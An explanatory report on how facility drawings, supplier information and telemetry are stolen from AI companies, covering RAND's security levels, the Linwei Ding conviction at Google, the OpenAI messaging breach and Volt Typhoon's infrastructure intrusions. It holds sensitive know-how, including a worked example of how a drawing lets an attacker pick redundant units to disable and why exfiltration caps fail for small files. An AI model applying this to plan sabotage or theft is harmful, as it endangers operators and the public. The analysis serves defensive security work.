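# Theft of data-centre designs, supplier information and telemetry from AI organisations

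## What secrets does an AI organisation hold besides its model weights?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep several kinds of information confidential. The best known is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The companies also have operational secrets, which are non-public information about their facilities, suppliers and telemetry, such as drawings of data centres and contracts with the firms that supply and service them. Telemetry is the continuous record of measurements that equipment and software send automatically to monitoring systems, including power draw, chip utilisation and usage logs.

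A competitor could use operational secrets to copy a facility or to work out what a company plans to build next. A hostile government or a criminal group could use them to prepare a break-in or sabotage. Research on the security of AI companies has dealt mainly with model weights. Most published guidance on protecting operational information comes from government agencies and covers data centres or industrial plants in general, so how far it applies to AI companies is partly inference.

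### The parts of an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Their specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), sit close together in tall cabinets called racks because they constantly exchange data. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, one of Nvidia's standard racks is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about as much power as 100 American homes use, and roughly ten times what a rack commonly draws in a data centre without AI work. Fast cables join many racks into a cluster, which can work on a single training run.

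A data centre draws electricity from the public grid, an on-site power plant, or both. OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, for example, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Between the power source and the racks, transformers lower the voltage, switchgear routes the current and isolates faults, and batteries carry the load while backup generators start. The generators usually burn diesel. According to Epoch AI, plans for one site in Project Rainier, a group of data centres for Anthropic, include 238 backup generators.

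Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and at such densities fans and air conditioning cannot remove it. Liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a separate water circuit, and chillers, which work like large refrigerators, move the heat outdoors. Some chillers blow air over their coils, while others send the heat to a tower where water evaporates. Engineers measure the site's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness, which is its total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives values near 1.10 for integrated liquid-cooled facilities, against about 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs. At 1.10, roughly nine-tenths of the electricity goes to the computers, so the site's main meter roughly indicates how hard the chips are working.

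Staff monitor and control a data centre's cooling, power and access through a building management system. It compares sensor readings with targets that engineers have set, and adjusts pumps, valves and fans. This system is an example of operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. The servers have a separate control system, the management network, which administrators use to switch machines on and off, install low-level software and read hardware sensors, even when a server's operating system has crashed. Most telemetry about the building comes from the building management system, and much of the telemetry about the cluster passes through the management network.

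### Weights, algorithmic insights and operational secrets

The American research organisation RAND (2024) confined its first report on AI security to the theft of weights, partly because it considered them the most valuable single item. They are the product of all the computing, data and research that went into a model, and a thief needs little more than rented computers to use them. RAND also considered weights easier to guard than other secrets. The files are large, reaching terabytes, and most people who work with a model need only its answers, so a company can keep the files behind an interface that does not allow copying. The model's architecture is "a much smaller piece of information" that many researchers and engineers must know and any of them could memorise.

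An AI organisation's secrets also include algorithmic insights, such as a model's architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines these as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. A better way to clean training data or a cheaper way to run a finished model would count. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group on AI security, described algorithmic secrets that amount to a couple of lines of code in *Security* (2025), a talk on data centres and model weights.

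Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately. An insight doesn't come with a working model, but a thief with enough computing power and skilled staff can apply it to every model they build afterwards. Facility drawings or a list of suppliers won't improve anyone's model, but they can show a competitor how a company operates and an attacker where it is exposed.

These categories overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight can be contained in configuration files, in hardware or in the infrastructure that serves a model to customers. The layout of a cluster's network is both a detail of the building and part of the know-how for training large models. Detailed records of a training run could also reveal a technique. Thiergart warned that the theft of algorithmic secrets can expose a company to better-informed sabotage, a risk usually associated with stolen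 drawings.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of AI security now uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. The report sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels (SL), each of which should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical actors | Matching level |
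| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
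| OC4 | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

A system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most operations of its class, but the claim for SL5 is only that a system could plausibly do the same for its own class. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3. That informal estimate is now well over a year old.

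To decide what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights. The experts rated how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker on a scale of 1 to 5. RAND then assigned the defence against each technique to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. Their answers varied widely on physical intrusion, spies and compromised suppliers, which are the routes that matter most for information about buildings.

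The 2026 report applies the method to algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco, and identified 44 attack vectors and defined five cumulative insight security levels. Six of the vectors are new, added mainly because people can pass on an insight in words or at a glance. An attacker can draw an employee into conversation, hire a former one, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. The central finding is that insights are dispersed across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. At SL2 a company can already keep its weights on servers and off every laptop, but it cannot confine insights in the same way. Participants ranked human intelligence, the recruitment or manipulation of people, as the most serious threat. They also thought attackers of every class, including OC1, could use several routes, such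 as exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees.

The 2026 framework's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person or supplier sees only what the work requires. It ranges from an informal habit at the second level to isolated facilities and separate staff at the fifth. All of this is based on the judgement of a small panel rather than a count of incidents, and according to the 2024 report, most operations by states never become public.

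Both RAND reports name "operational infrastructure" as a part of AI security but exclude it from their scope, so neither assigns a security level to a set of data-centre drawings. Their reasoning still applies to operational secrets. The 2026 report judges how exposed an insight is by its size, how many people need it, where it is kept and whether outsiders can observe it. On the first three counts, most operational secrets look much more like insights than like weights. Two of RAND's attack vectors, vendors with access to information and extra copies in less secure places, would both cover a drawing on an architect's laptop.

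### An inventory

The closest thing to a ready-made list is *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in 2025 with the FBI and agencies from five other countries. This guidance for operators of industrial equipment sorts the information worth protecting into five groups: design information, business information such as supplier contracts, data that identify and authorise users, operational data from the equipment, and risk assessments. Applying these groups to an AI company and adding records about the computing itself gives eight types of information.

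| Type of secret | Who outside the company holds it | How long it stays useful | What a thief gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility drawings: floor plans, power and cooling diagrams | Architects, engineers, builders, utilities, permitting offices | Years to decades, until a rebuild | The location of critical equipment and of the parts that have no backup; a design to copy |
| Network configuration: diagrams, device settings, software versions | Managed service providers, equipment makers, installers | Months to years; longest for building controls | A map of connections and of outdated software |
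| Security plans: guards, alarms, locks, test results | Security firms, alarm installers, some prospective customers | Months for routines, years for walls and doors | Knowledge of weak points and of how staff would respond |
| Supplier lists and contracts | The suppliers, their subcontractors, lenders, lawyers | The length of the contract, often years | Names of firms to impersonate or break into; prices and terms |
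| Capacity schedules: dates for chips, power and buildings | Chip makers, utilities, landlords, investors | Until the date passes | A competitor's plans; the timing of deliveries and handovers |
| Facility telemetry: power, temperatures, alarms | Makers and maintainers of cooling, power and control equipment | Hours for a live reading, years for a long record | The plant's normal behaviour, its spare capacity and its faults |
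| Cluster telemetry: chip use, failures, network traffic | Cloud hosts, chip makers' support staff, monitoring services | Days to months, longer for a record of a major training run | The size, timing and progress of training runs |
| Usage logs: who used a model, when and for what | Cloud resellers, analytics and support contractors | Months to years; personal details do not expire | Customers' identities and habits; the level of demand |

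The second column draws on guidance for data centres and on ordinary practice in construction and hosting, since AI companies do not normally publish such lists. The third is an estimate of how soon an operator would change the thing described. It is based on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' idea of an insight's "shelf life", which is how long the insight keeps its special value. An insight loses that value when the field moves on or somebody else discovers it, much as a drawing does when the building changes or when anyone can see the same facts from the road or in satellite images.

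NCSC warns of an aggregation risk, in which several pieces of information can together support an attack that none of them would support alone. For example, a drawing identifies a room, a contract names the firm that has access to it, and a maintenance record gives the dates of the firm's visits. Three companies may hold these documents, each with good reason to regard its own as routine. When a company decides what to protect, it therefore has to consider what a thief may already have from elsewhere, which it can know only in part.

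The items in the table do not all deserve the same effort. Last week's temperature readings have little value on their own, and a delivery schedule loses its value once the trucks have arrived. The results of a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in and record what worked, deserve more effort because they are short and readable and save a thief the work of analysis.

### Why these secrets are hard to protect

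Limiting how fast data can leave is one of the more promising defences for weights, but it does not protect these files because they are so small. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, proposes keeping weights inside isolated enclaves and having hardware cap the rate at which data can leave, so that even an undetected thief would need an impractically long time to extract a model. The draft leaves each organisation to set the cap according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects. This section uses a limit of 1 megabit per second as an example.

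At 1 million bits per second, copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A five-terabyte model would take about 15 months, which gives defenders many chances to notice the steady outward flow. A 50-megabyte set of drawings (400 million bits) would take 400 seconds, or under seven minutes.

Lowering the cap does not solve the problem. To keep the drawings from leaving for 93 days, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 20,000, to 50 bits per second. At that rate, a single 1,000-word answer, about 6,000 bytes, would take 16 minutes to cross the boundary, and the enclave would be of little use. Thiergart and colleagues say that the method assumes models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that an organisation needs other controls where this is not true. It is not true of anything in the inventory, except perhaps very large log archives.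 For example, if 1,000 racks each reported their power draw once a minute in eight bytes, the whole stream would come to about 1,000 bits per second. That is a thousandth of the illustrative cap, and the stream could pass unnoticed among legitimate traffic.

The drawings would rarely be inside the enclave anyway, because people elsewhere need them. Epoch AI reports that around 3,000 workers from multiple organisations were on the Abilene site in July 2025, and concludes that it is hard to vet everyone or prevent leaks entirely. Operators still depend on outsiders after construction. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) observes that managed service providers often run a data centre's infrastructure and connect to its networks to do so. NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, advised operators to give bidders details of the security of meet-me rooms under a non-disclosure agreement. These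 are the rooms where the cables of different networks join. Firms that lose the bid have therefore seen the security arrangements too. The agreement gives the operator grounds to sue, but it does not secure the bidder's computers.

An AI organisation can keep its weights behind an interface because users need only the model's answers, but a pipefitter has to read the data centre's drawings. The organisation can still limit what each person sees, and NPSA recommends sharing sensitive design information only with those who need it. An electrical contractor can often work from the drawings for one building, while the engineers who test the whole site before it opens and the operators who trace faults need a wider set. NPSA also suggests coded labels in the halls that hold the computers, so that an intruder cannot easily tell what the equipment does.

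Defenders also need the information in one place. NCSC urges operators to build a "definitive record" of their equipment and connections, because nobody can secure a system they do not understand, but it warns that the finished record is a high-value target. Operators cannot just lock the record away, because NCSC also advises making sure that staff can reach it during an incident, when they may need it to restore service. The SL5 draft raises a similar problem by calling for a comprehensive inventory of suppliers, the products each provides and the risk each poses, which would also help an attacker choose targets. One trusted person is enough to lose such information. In her talk, Thiergart described an engineer who walked out of Google with hundreds of confidential documents.

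A company can often do little once this information is stolen. An administrator can cancel a stolen password within minutes, but nobody can move a substation, reroute a water main or thicken a wall that quickly. NCSC notes that exposed information about operational technology (OT) stays relevant longer than information about ordinary computer systems, because the physical equipment remains in service for so long. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)* says that OT networks often contain obsolete products, so an old list of software versions may still be accurate.

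That experience comes from older industries, and it applies to some parts of an AI data centre better than others. Companies replace AI chips within a few years, and details of a cluster's configuration go out of date with them, but the building shell, the power chain and much of the cooling plant remain. Stolen documents can also mislead a thief, because plants often come to differ from their original designs. NCSC therefore tells operators to check old drawings against what their engineers know and what their monitoring shows. A thief who has the drawings cannot make that check without also stealing recent telemetry.

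## Who has stolen such secrets from AI companies, and why?

In the best-documented theft, one Google software engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential information about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023 while arranging a new career in China. His trial in San Francisco in January 2026 made public his messages, his upload history and the course of Google's investigation. There is much less evidence about other cases, and none of the cases described here involves a thief preparing sabotage.

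### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the infrastructure of its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the stolen trade secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and of the systems built around them and around GPUs. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer, and the SmartNIC, a custom network card that speeds up traffic within a cluster.

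In the inventory above, this material comes closest to network configuration, though it also includes a good deal of algorithmic insight. Nothing on the Department's list concerns floor plans, power and cooling diagrams, supplier contracts or telemetry. The documents would help someone design a supercomputer but would be much less useful for cutting off a data centre's electricity.

Published figures for the size of the theft vary because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of those documents, totalling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. If an average page took up 200 kilobytes, all 14,000 would come to 2.8 gigabytes. Transferring them out at the 1-megabit-per-second limit from the earlier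 example would take a little over six hours.

### How he copied it, and for whom

The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, reconstructed the theft from the trial. Ding opened confidential pages on Moma, Google's intranet, and pasted text or screenshots into the Notes app on his work laptop. He converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. On 21 May 2022 he uploaded 129 files. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600, and he continued until the following spring. Because he pasted the content into new files, a monitoring tool that tracked only the original documents could easily have missed the copies. Prosecutors described the method as concealment. Ding's lawyers said the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and he had in fact kept copious notes since his first day, including a summary of a self-help book.

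Ding had been looking for a job in China since 2020. A recruiter introduced him to six companies without success, and one thought he had too little experience of GPU development. In spring 2022 the recruiter put him in touch with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, who needed a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to Yuan in May, the month of the first upload, and in June Yuan offered him the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's engineers about Moma. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. He added that although the documents were confidential, what an employee knew was no longer confidential once they had left.

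After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the two men planned a supercomputer made of Nvidia chips, with software to manage it, and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million. None of the investors they approached in April 2023 invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation. Ding left Rongshu that month and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator. Prosecutors alleged that he explained Google's technology as if it were his own in his demonstration video, and that he invented an email account for a Google vice-president who could give him a reference. In October he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A month later, in his slides for MiraclePlus's investor day in Beijing, he proposed to replicate and upgrade Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions.

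Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023. Its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files from his work computer, some with information about employees, and suspected that he planned to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him by video on 8 December, while he was in China. Ding denied looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. An intern had been using Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer that same month, less than two weeks before he resigned.

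On 29 December 2023 Google received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing. Its investigators checked the logs from his laptop and found hundreds of uploads, the earliest of them 19 months old. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024. Google had held the evidence for months, but had no reason to look for it until Ding publicised his activities. A more discreet insider might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

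### Two federal offences

Prosecutors charged Ding under two sections of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, both of which apply only to trade secrets. Under the Act, information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

To prove theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count. Economic espionage has a maximum of 15 years, and prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, one of its agents or an organisation that it substantially controls. In *United States v. Zheng* (*113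 F.4th 280*), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors do not have to prove any state sponsorship or coordination, because the statute mentions foreign governments only in describing the defendant's state of mind. An engineer who acts on his own initiative can therefore commit economic espionage if he has the required intent or knowledge.

One of Ding's main defences was that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. His lawyer argued that thousands of employees could open the documents and that "Google chose openness over security", according to The Hacker News' *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted for Stealing 2,000 AI Trade Secrets for China Startup* (2026). The jury rejected this argument, and the judge later let the theft convictions stand. Wide access inside a company does not by itself destroy a trade secret, because the protective measures need only be reasonable.

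An AI organisation would have more to prove if the stolen item were a set of building plans. Because so many outsiders hold copies, the owner would need to show that it had bound them to confidentiality and limited what each received. Anything visible from the road or published in a permit is not secret. Engineers may use their general skill and experience in a new job, but the law can protect a specific secret even if an engineer has only memorised it. Ding's reply to Yuan about documents and knowledge roughly described this rule but overstated what a departing employee may use.

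### Verdict, acquittal and appeals

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each of seven categories of trade secrets. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). His lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June but postponed deciding whether the government had proved an intent to benefit China. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

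The acquittal depended largely on dates. The strongest evidence of a link with the Chinese state came from the autumn of 2023, when Ding was negotiating with Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, and visiting officials at a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. He also applied to a Shanghai talent programme, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But the uploads that prosecutors had presented as the theft ended in April 2023. Chhabria said at a hearing in June that he found it very hard to infer an intention in April from what Ding did in September or October. The prosecutors pointed to the download of December 2023, which came after the official contacts had begun, but Chhabria doubted that they had ever presented it to the jury as a theft.

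The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the ruling to the difference between Chinese companies and the Chinese state. That difference mattered, but the order, as Mint quotes it, refers to what Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe", when he copied the files. Prosecutors had not proved that he intended to help the Chinese government during those months, and the order leaves open whether he hoped to do so later.

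The sentence was also far lighter than the government wanted. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, while the defence proposed three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria imposed 12 months less one day. He considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for such a serious offence, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay more than $189,000 in restitution. He was fined $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

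The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. The Straits Times's *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, but The Wire China describes an agreement of 20 November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus a 7 percent stake. The State Department can impose sanctions without a trial, so they are an official accusation and do not settle whether MiraclePlus invested.

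It is also unclear how much the documents helped him. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or opened them after the upload. Much of the material described TPUs, which Google designs for itself, whereas Zhisuan's early plans relied on Nvidia chips. The documents about GPU systems and networking were closer to his needs. One Chinese company had told the recruiter that Google's infrastructure was so self-contained that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. If so, copied designs would also lose some of their value outside Google, especially for a firm with three employees and little money. A large company with its own chip designers could have made better use of them.

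### The intrusion at OpenAI

In 2023 someone gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, mentions the breach in a single sentence. It reports no theft of weights and gives no culprit, motive or time to detection, so the episode is useful mainly as an example of design secrets being kept in internal messages.

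Engineers have to discuss a design to work on it, and their discussions accumulate in a system that most staff can access. Operational secrets probably spread this way as easily as the algorithmic insights that RAND's 2026 panel considered. For example, an engineer asking a colleague why a delivery is late may name the supplier, the part and the building in one message. A company could lose this information even if its model weights were perfectly secure.

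Ding's job gave him access to the documents, and he took them in bulk over about a year. Whoever entered OpenAI's messaging system got conversations instead of finished documentation. Conversations are harder to use, but they can include doubts, failures and plans that never reach a formal document. Ding's messages and his pitches to investors show fairly clearly that he wanted a senior job and then a company of his own. No comparable evidence of the OpenAI intruder's motive is public.

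These two cases cannot show how common such thefts are. Companies have reasons to stay silent about a breach. When they do sue over trade secrets, the complaint contains only their side's allegations, and they often settle before a court decides what happened.

### Why covert state theft seldom reaches a court

Courts have dealt with suspected state theft in older industries, with mixed results. The law firm Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) describes the case of Walter Liew, a California businessman convicted by a jury in 2014 after selling the chemical company DuPont's trade secrets to Chinese state-owned firms. The government also charged China's state-owned Pangang Group Companies over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts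 how the Justice Department dropped that prosecution mid-trial, after about 15 years. Daily Journal reports that a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chip maker, after a trial without a jury.

A covert operation by an intelligence agency would be even harder to bring to court. The victim has to notice the theft, and Google took 19 months to understand what an employee with no known training in espionage had done. Investigators then have to identify the thieves and take them into custody. The law firm Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* observes that criminal and civil cases often fall short when the thieves or those who benefit are overseas. A government that knows who was responsible may also prefer to say nothing, since a public trial could reveal how it found out. At trial, prosecutors must prove that the defendant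 intended to benefit a foreign state, which they failed to do in the case against Ding.

The lack of espionage convictions is only weak evidence that states have not stolen from AI companies. Suppose states had carried out ten such thefts, each with an independent 5 percent chance of ending in an espionage conviction. The chance of seeing no convictions would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With no thefts, it would be 100 percent, which is only about 1.7 times as high. These figures are invented, but the ratio stays small as long as convictions are rare. Someone who already had good reason to suspect state theft should therefore hardly change their mind. The lack of convictions is still slight evidence of fewer thefts, though, so nobody can cite it as a sign that the spies are skilful.

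Theft in preparation for sabotage would be even less likely to appear in these records. Ding was exposed because he had to advertise for investors and customers. A saboteur needs neither and could keep a stolen drawing for years without showing it to anyone outside the operation. Trade-secret law would also fit such a theft poorly. The theft offence requires an economic benefit to someone, which a person planning a blackout may not intend. The economic espionage offence could cover theft for a foreign state's military purposes, but only if the drawing counted as a trade secret. Prosecutors might well choose a hacking or sabotage charge instead, and a search of trade-secret cases would then miss the theft.

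## How could knowledge of a facility's design help someone attack it?

Linwei Ding copied Google's designs because he hoped to build something similar, but a saboteur could use stolen drawings to learn what to damage and how to reach it. US agencies have accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of collecting this kind of information from American pipelines, utilities and government networks since 2011. No public report describes anyone using stolen drawings to attack a data centre, so the best evidence comes from those other industries, and it concerns preparation more than damage.

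### What an attacker learns from a design

An attacker first has to choose a site. Satellite images and building permits already reveal where many data centres are and roughly how large they are, but they are less useful for judging how much depends on each one. A company may be able to move one site's work elsewhere within minutes, while another site runs a training job that no other cluster is large enough to take over. Internal network diagrams and capacity schedules can show an attacker which sites would be hard to replace.

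An attacker gains most from knowing which equipment the rest of a site relies on. A component is a single point of failure if the whole system stops when it does. Engineers remove such points where they can, but two supposedly separate supplies may still share a room or a cable route. An outsider cannot easily see this, but power and cooling diagrams show what connects to what. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) explains that the software used to manage large data centres can produce live power diagrams with the current load and capacity. These are likely to be more up to date than an architect's plans.

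Floor plans and security plans help an intruder enter a facility. They show which doors and checkpoints lie between the street and a particular room, and an intruder who knows the route spends less time inside. They also reduce the need for scouting visits, when guards or cameras might notice the intruder. Staff and contractors already know much of this, so the plans matter most to an attacker without an insider's help.

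A cyber attack on operational technology (OT) takes more preparation. Someone who breaks into a building management system may still not know which controller runs which pump, or what the plant will do if that pump stops. SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* describes a widely used model of such attacks, in which hackers develop and test an attack on specific control systems in the second stage. With manuals and wiring diagrams, they can do much of that work on their own equipment, where the victim's alarms cannot detect it.

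Hackers with access to a victim's operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, could manipulate the heating and air conditioning of server rooms, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners. Halls full of AI chips are especially sensitive to heat. Lava Labs, a company that ranked ten security risks to AI data centres, concluded that a facility failure spreads further in them than in older designs, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. But it ranked insecure facility systems only sixth, among the risks that are generally easier to detect and recover from. Official guidance for AI sites hardly covers the security of facility systems yet. *AI Data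 Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and its power and cooling controls to a separate initiative.

### Forty units that look alike

An accurate drawing can show an attacker which equipment to target. Suppose a plant has 40 units that look alike, and two of them back each other up. If both of those fail, something essential stops, but losing just one of them, or any of the other 38, has no serious effect. An attacker with the drawing would know which two to disable. Without it, an attacker who can disable only two units and picks them at random has a 1 in 780 chance of choosing the right pair, since there are 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 possible pairs.

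The difference is this large because the attacker gets only two attempts. An attacker who could keep disabling units one by one would eventually hit both units in the pair, after disabling 27 on average. In practice, staff may notice the failures and intervene. The table gives the attacker's chance of disabling both units first, assuming each failure has the same independent chance of prompting staff to end the attack.

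| Chance that staff end the attack after each failure | Success with an accurate drawing | Success when trying units in random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100%, after 27 units on average |
| 10% | 90% | about 11% |
| 50% | 50% | about 1 in 390 |
| 90% | 10% | about 1 in 6,300 |

Better monitoring lowers both attackers' chances of success, but it lowers the uninformed attacker's far more because that attacker needs many more attempts. The drawing multiplies the chance of success by about eight at the 10 percent level and by more than 600 at the 90 percent level. A well-monitored plant is much safer overall, but a leaked drawing removes a larger share of its protection.

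Redundancy also lowers the chance of success. If a third unit could take over from the pair, an attacker with the drawing would have to disable all three. With a 50 percent chance of being stopped after each unit fails, they would succeed 25 percent of the time instead of 50. Someone choosing three units at random would pick the right three once in 9,880 tries. Real sites differ in how much spare equipment they have. Lee describes a four-tier classification from the Telecommunications Industry Association, an American trade body, that takes account of redundancy in power and cooling, with the fourth tier rated the most resilient. An operator that can move its work to another site has further protection that a drawing of the first site would not reveal.

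The example also assumes that the attacker can reach every unit and is certain to disable it, that the drawing is up to date, and that only one pair matters. The last assumption has a large effect. If the 40 units formed 20 such pairs and losing any one pair were enough, an attacker who picked two units at random would succeed once in 39 tries on average. The drawing would also be of little use to a hacker who controlled all 40 units from one computer and did not mind shutting them all down. It is most useful to an attacker who can make only a few attempts, or who wants the damage to look like an ordinary fault.

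### What hackers have collected from other infrastructure

In December 2011, employees of American gas pipeline companies began to receive carefully written emails meant to get them to open malicious files. According to *Chinese Gas Pipeline Intrusion Campaign, 2011 to 2013*, which CISA and the FBI issued in 2021, Chinese state-sponsored hackers targeted 23 pipeline operators between 2011 and 2013. Investigators confirmed 13 break-ins and three near misses, and could not establish how far the hackers got in the other seven cases.

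The intruders searched document stores for files about SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. They took system manuals, personnel lists, usernames and passwords, details of dial-up connections and information about the sites of remote control units. CISA and the FBI judged that this information would have allowed the intruders to operate the pipelines without authorisation and cause physical consequences. The agencies found no attempt to do so, although many of the victims' logs were missing.

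One victim set up a decoy system containing documents that appeared to describe its SCADA equipment, along with decoy financial and business files. Within 15 minutes the hackers had taken the SCADA decoys, and they ignored the financial ones. A thief who wanted to copy the company's business or profit from its plans would probably have looked at both. This is unusually direct evidence of what the intruders were after, although it comes from a single organisation's account of its own test.

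The hackers also appear to have sought information by phone. Soon after one pipeline operator had removed the hackers and reset its passwords, a man who claimed to work for a large computer security firm called its network engineers several times, but no other department. He said he was conducting a national survey and asked what firewalls, protective software and intrusion detection the company used. The agencies believed that he was connected with the campaign. He was asking for much of the same information that a stolen security plan would contain.

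A decade later, US agencies found similar behaviour in Volt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state. In February 2024 CISA and its partners said the group had broken into the office networks of several organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Its choice of targets and its behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage, so the US agencies judged with high confidence that it was positioning itself to disrupt OT during a crisis.

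An attacker could use design diagrams to learn what a facility's equipment does, and stored connection settings to reach it. In one confirmed break-in, Volt Typhoon gathered documents from a file server and probably copied them out. The documents included diagrams of SCADA systems, switchgear and relays, the devices that detect electrical faults and cut off the affected circuit. In another, the hackers browsed folders that contained construction drawings and material on vulnerability testing. At a water utility, they spent nine months moving between servers and found stored connection settings that may have given them access to treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

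The most publicly detailed case is that of Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts. In November 2023, the utility discovered that Volt Typhoon had been in its network since February. Dragos, an industrial security company that worked on the case, told SecurityWeek that the intruders were trying to take OT operating procedures and data on the grid's spatial layout. Dragos thought this information could show them exactly where to attack if they later decided to. It also reported that the group had taken geographic data about energy systems from other victims.

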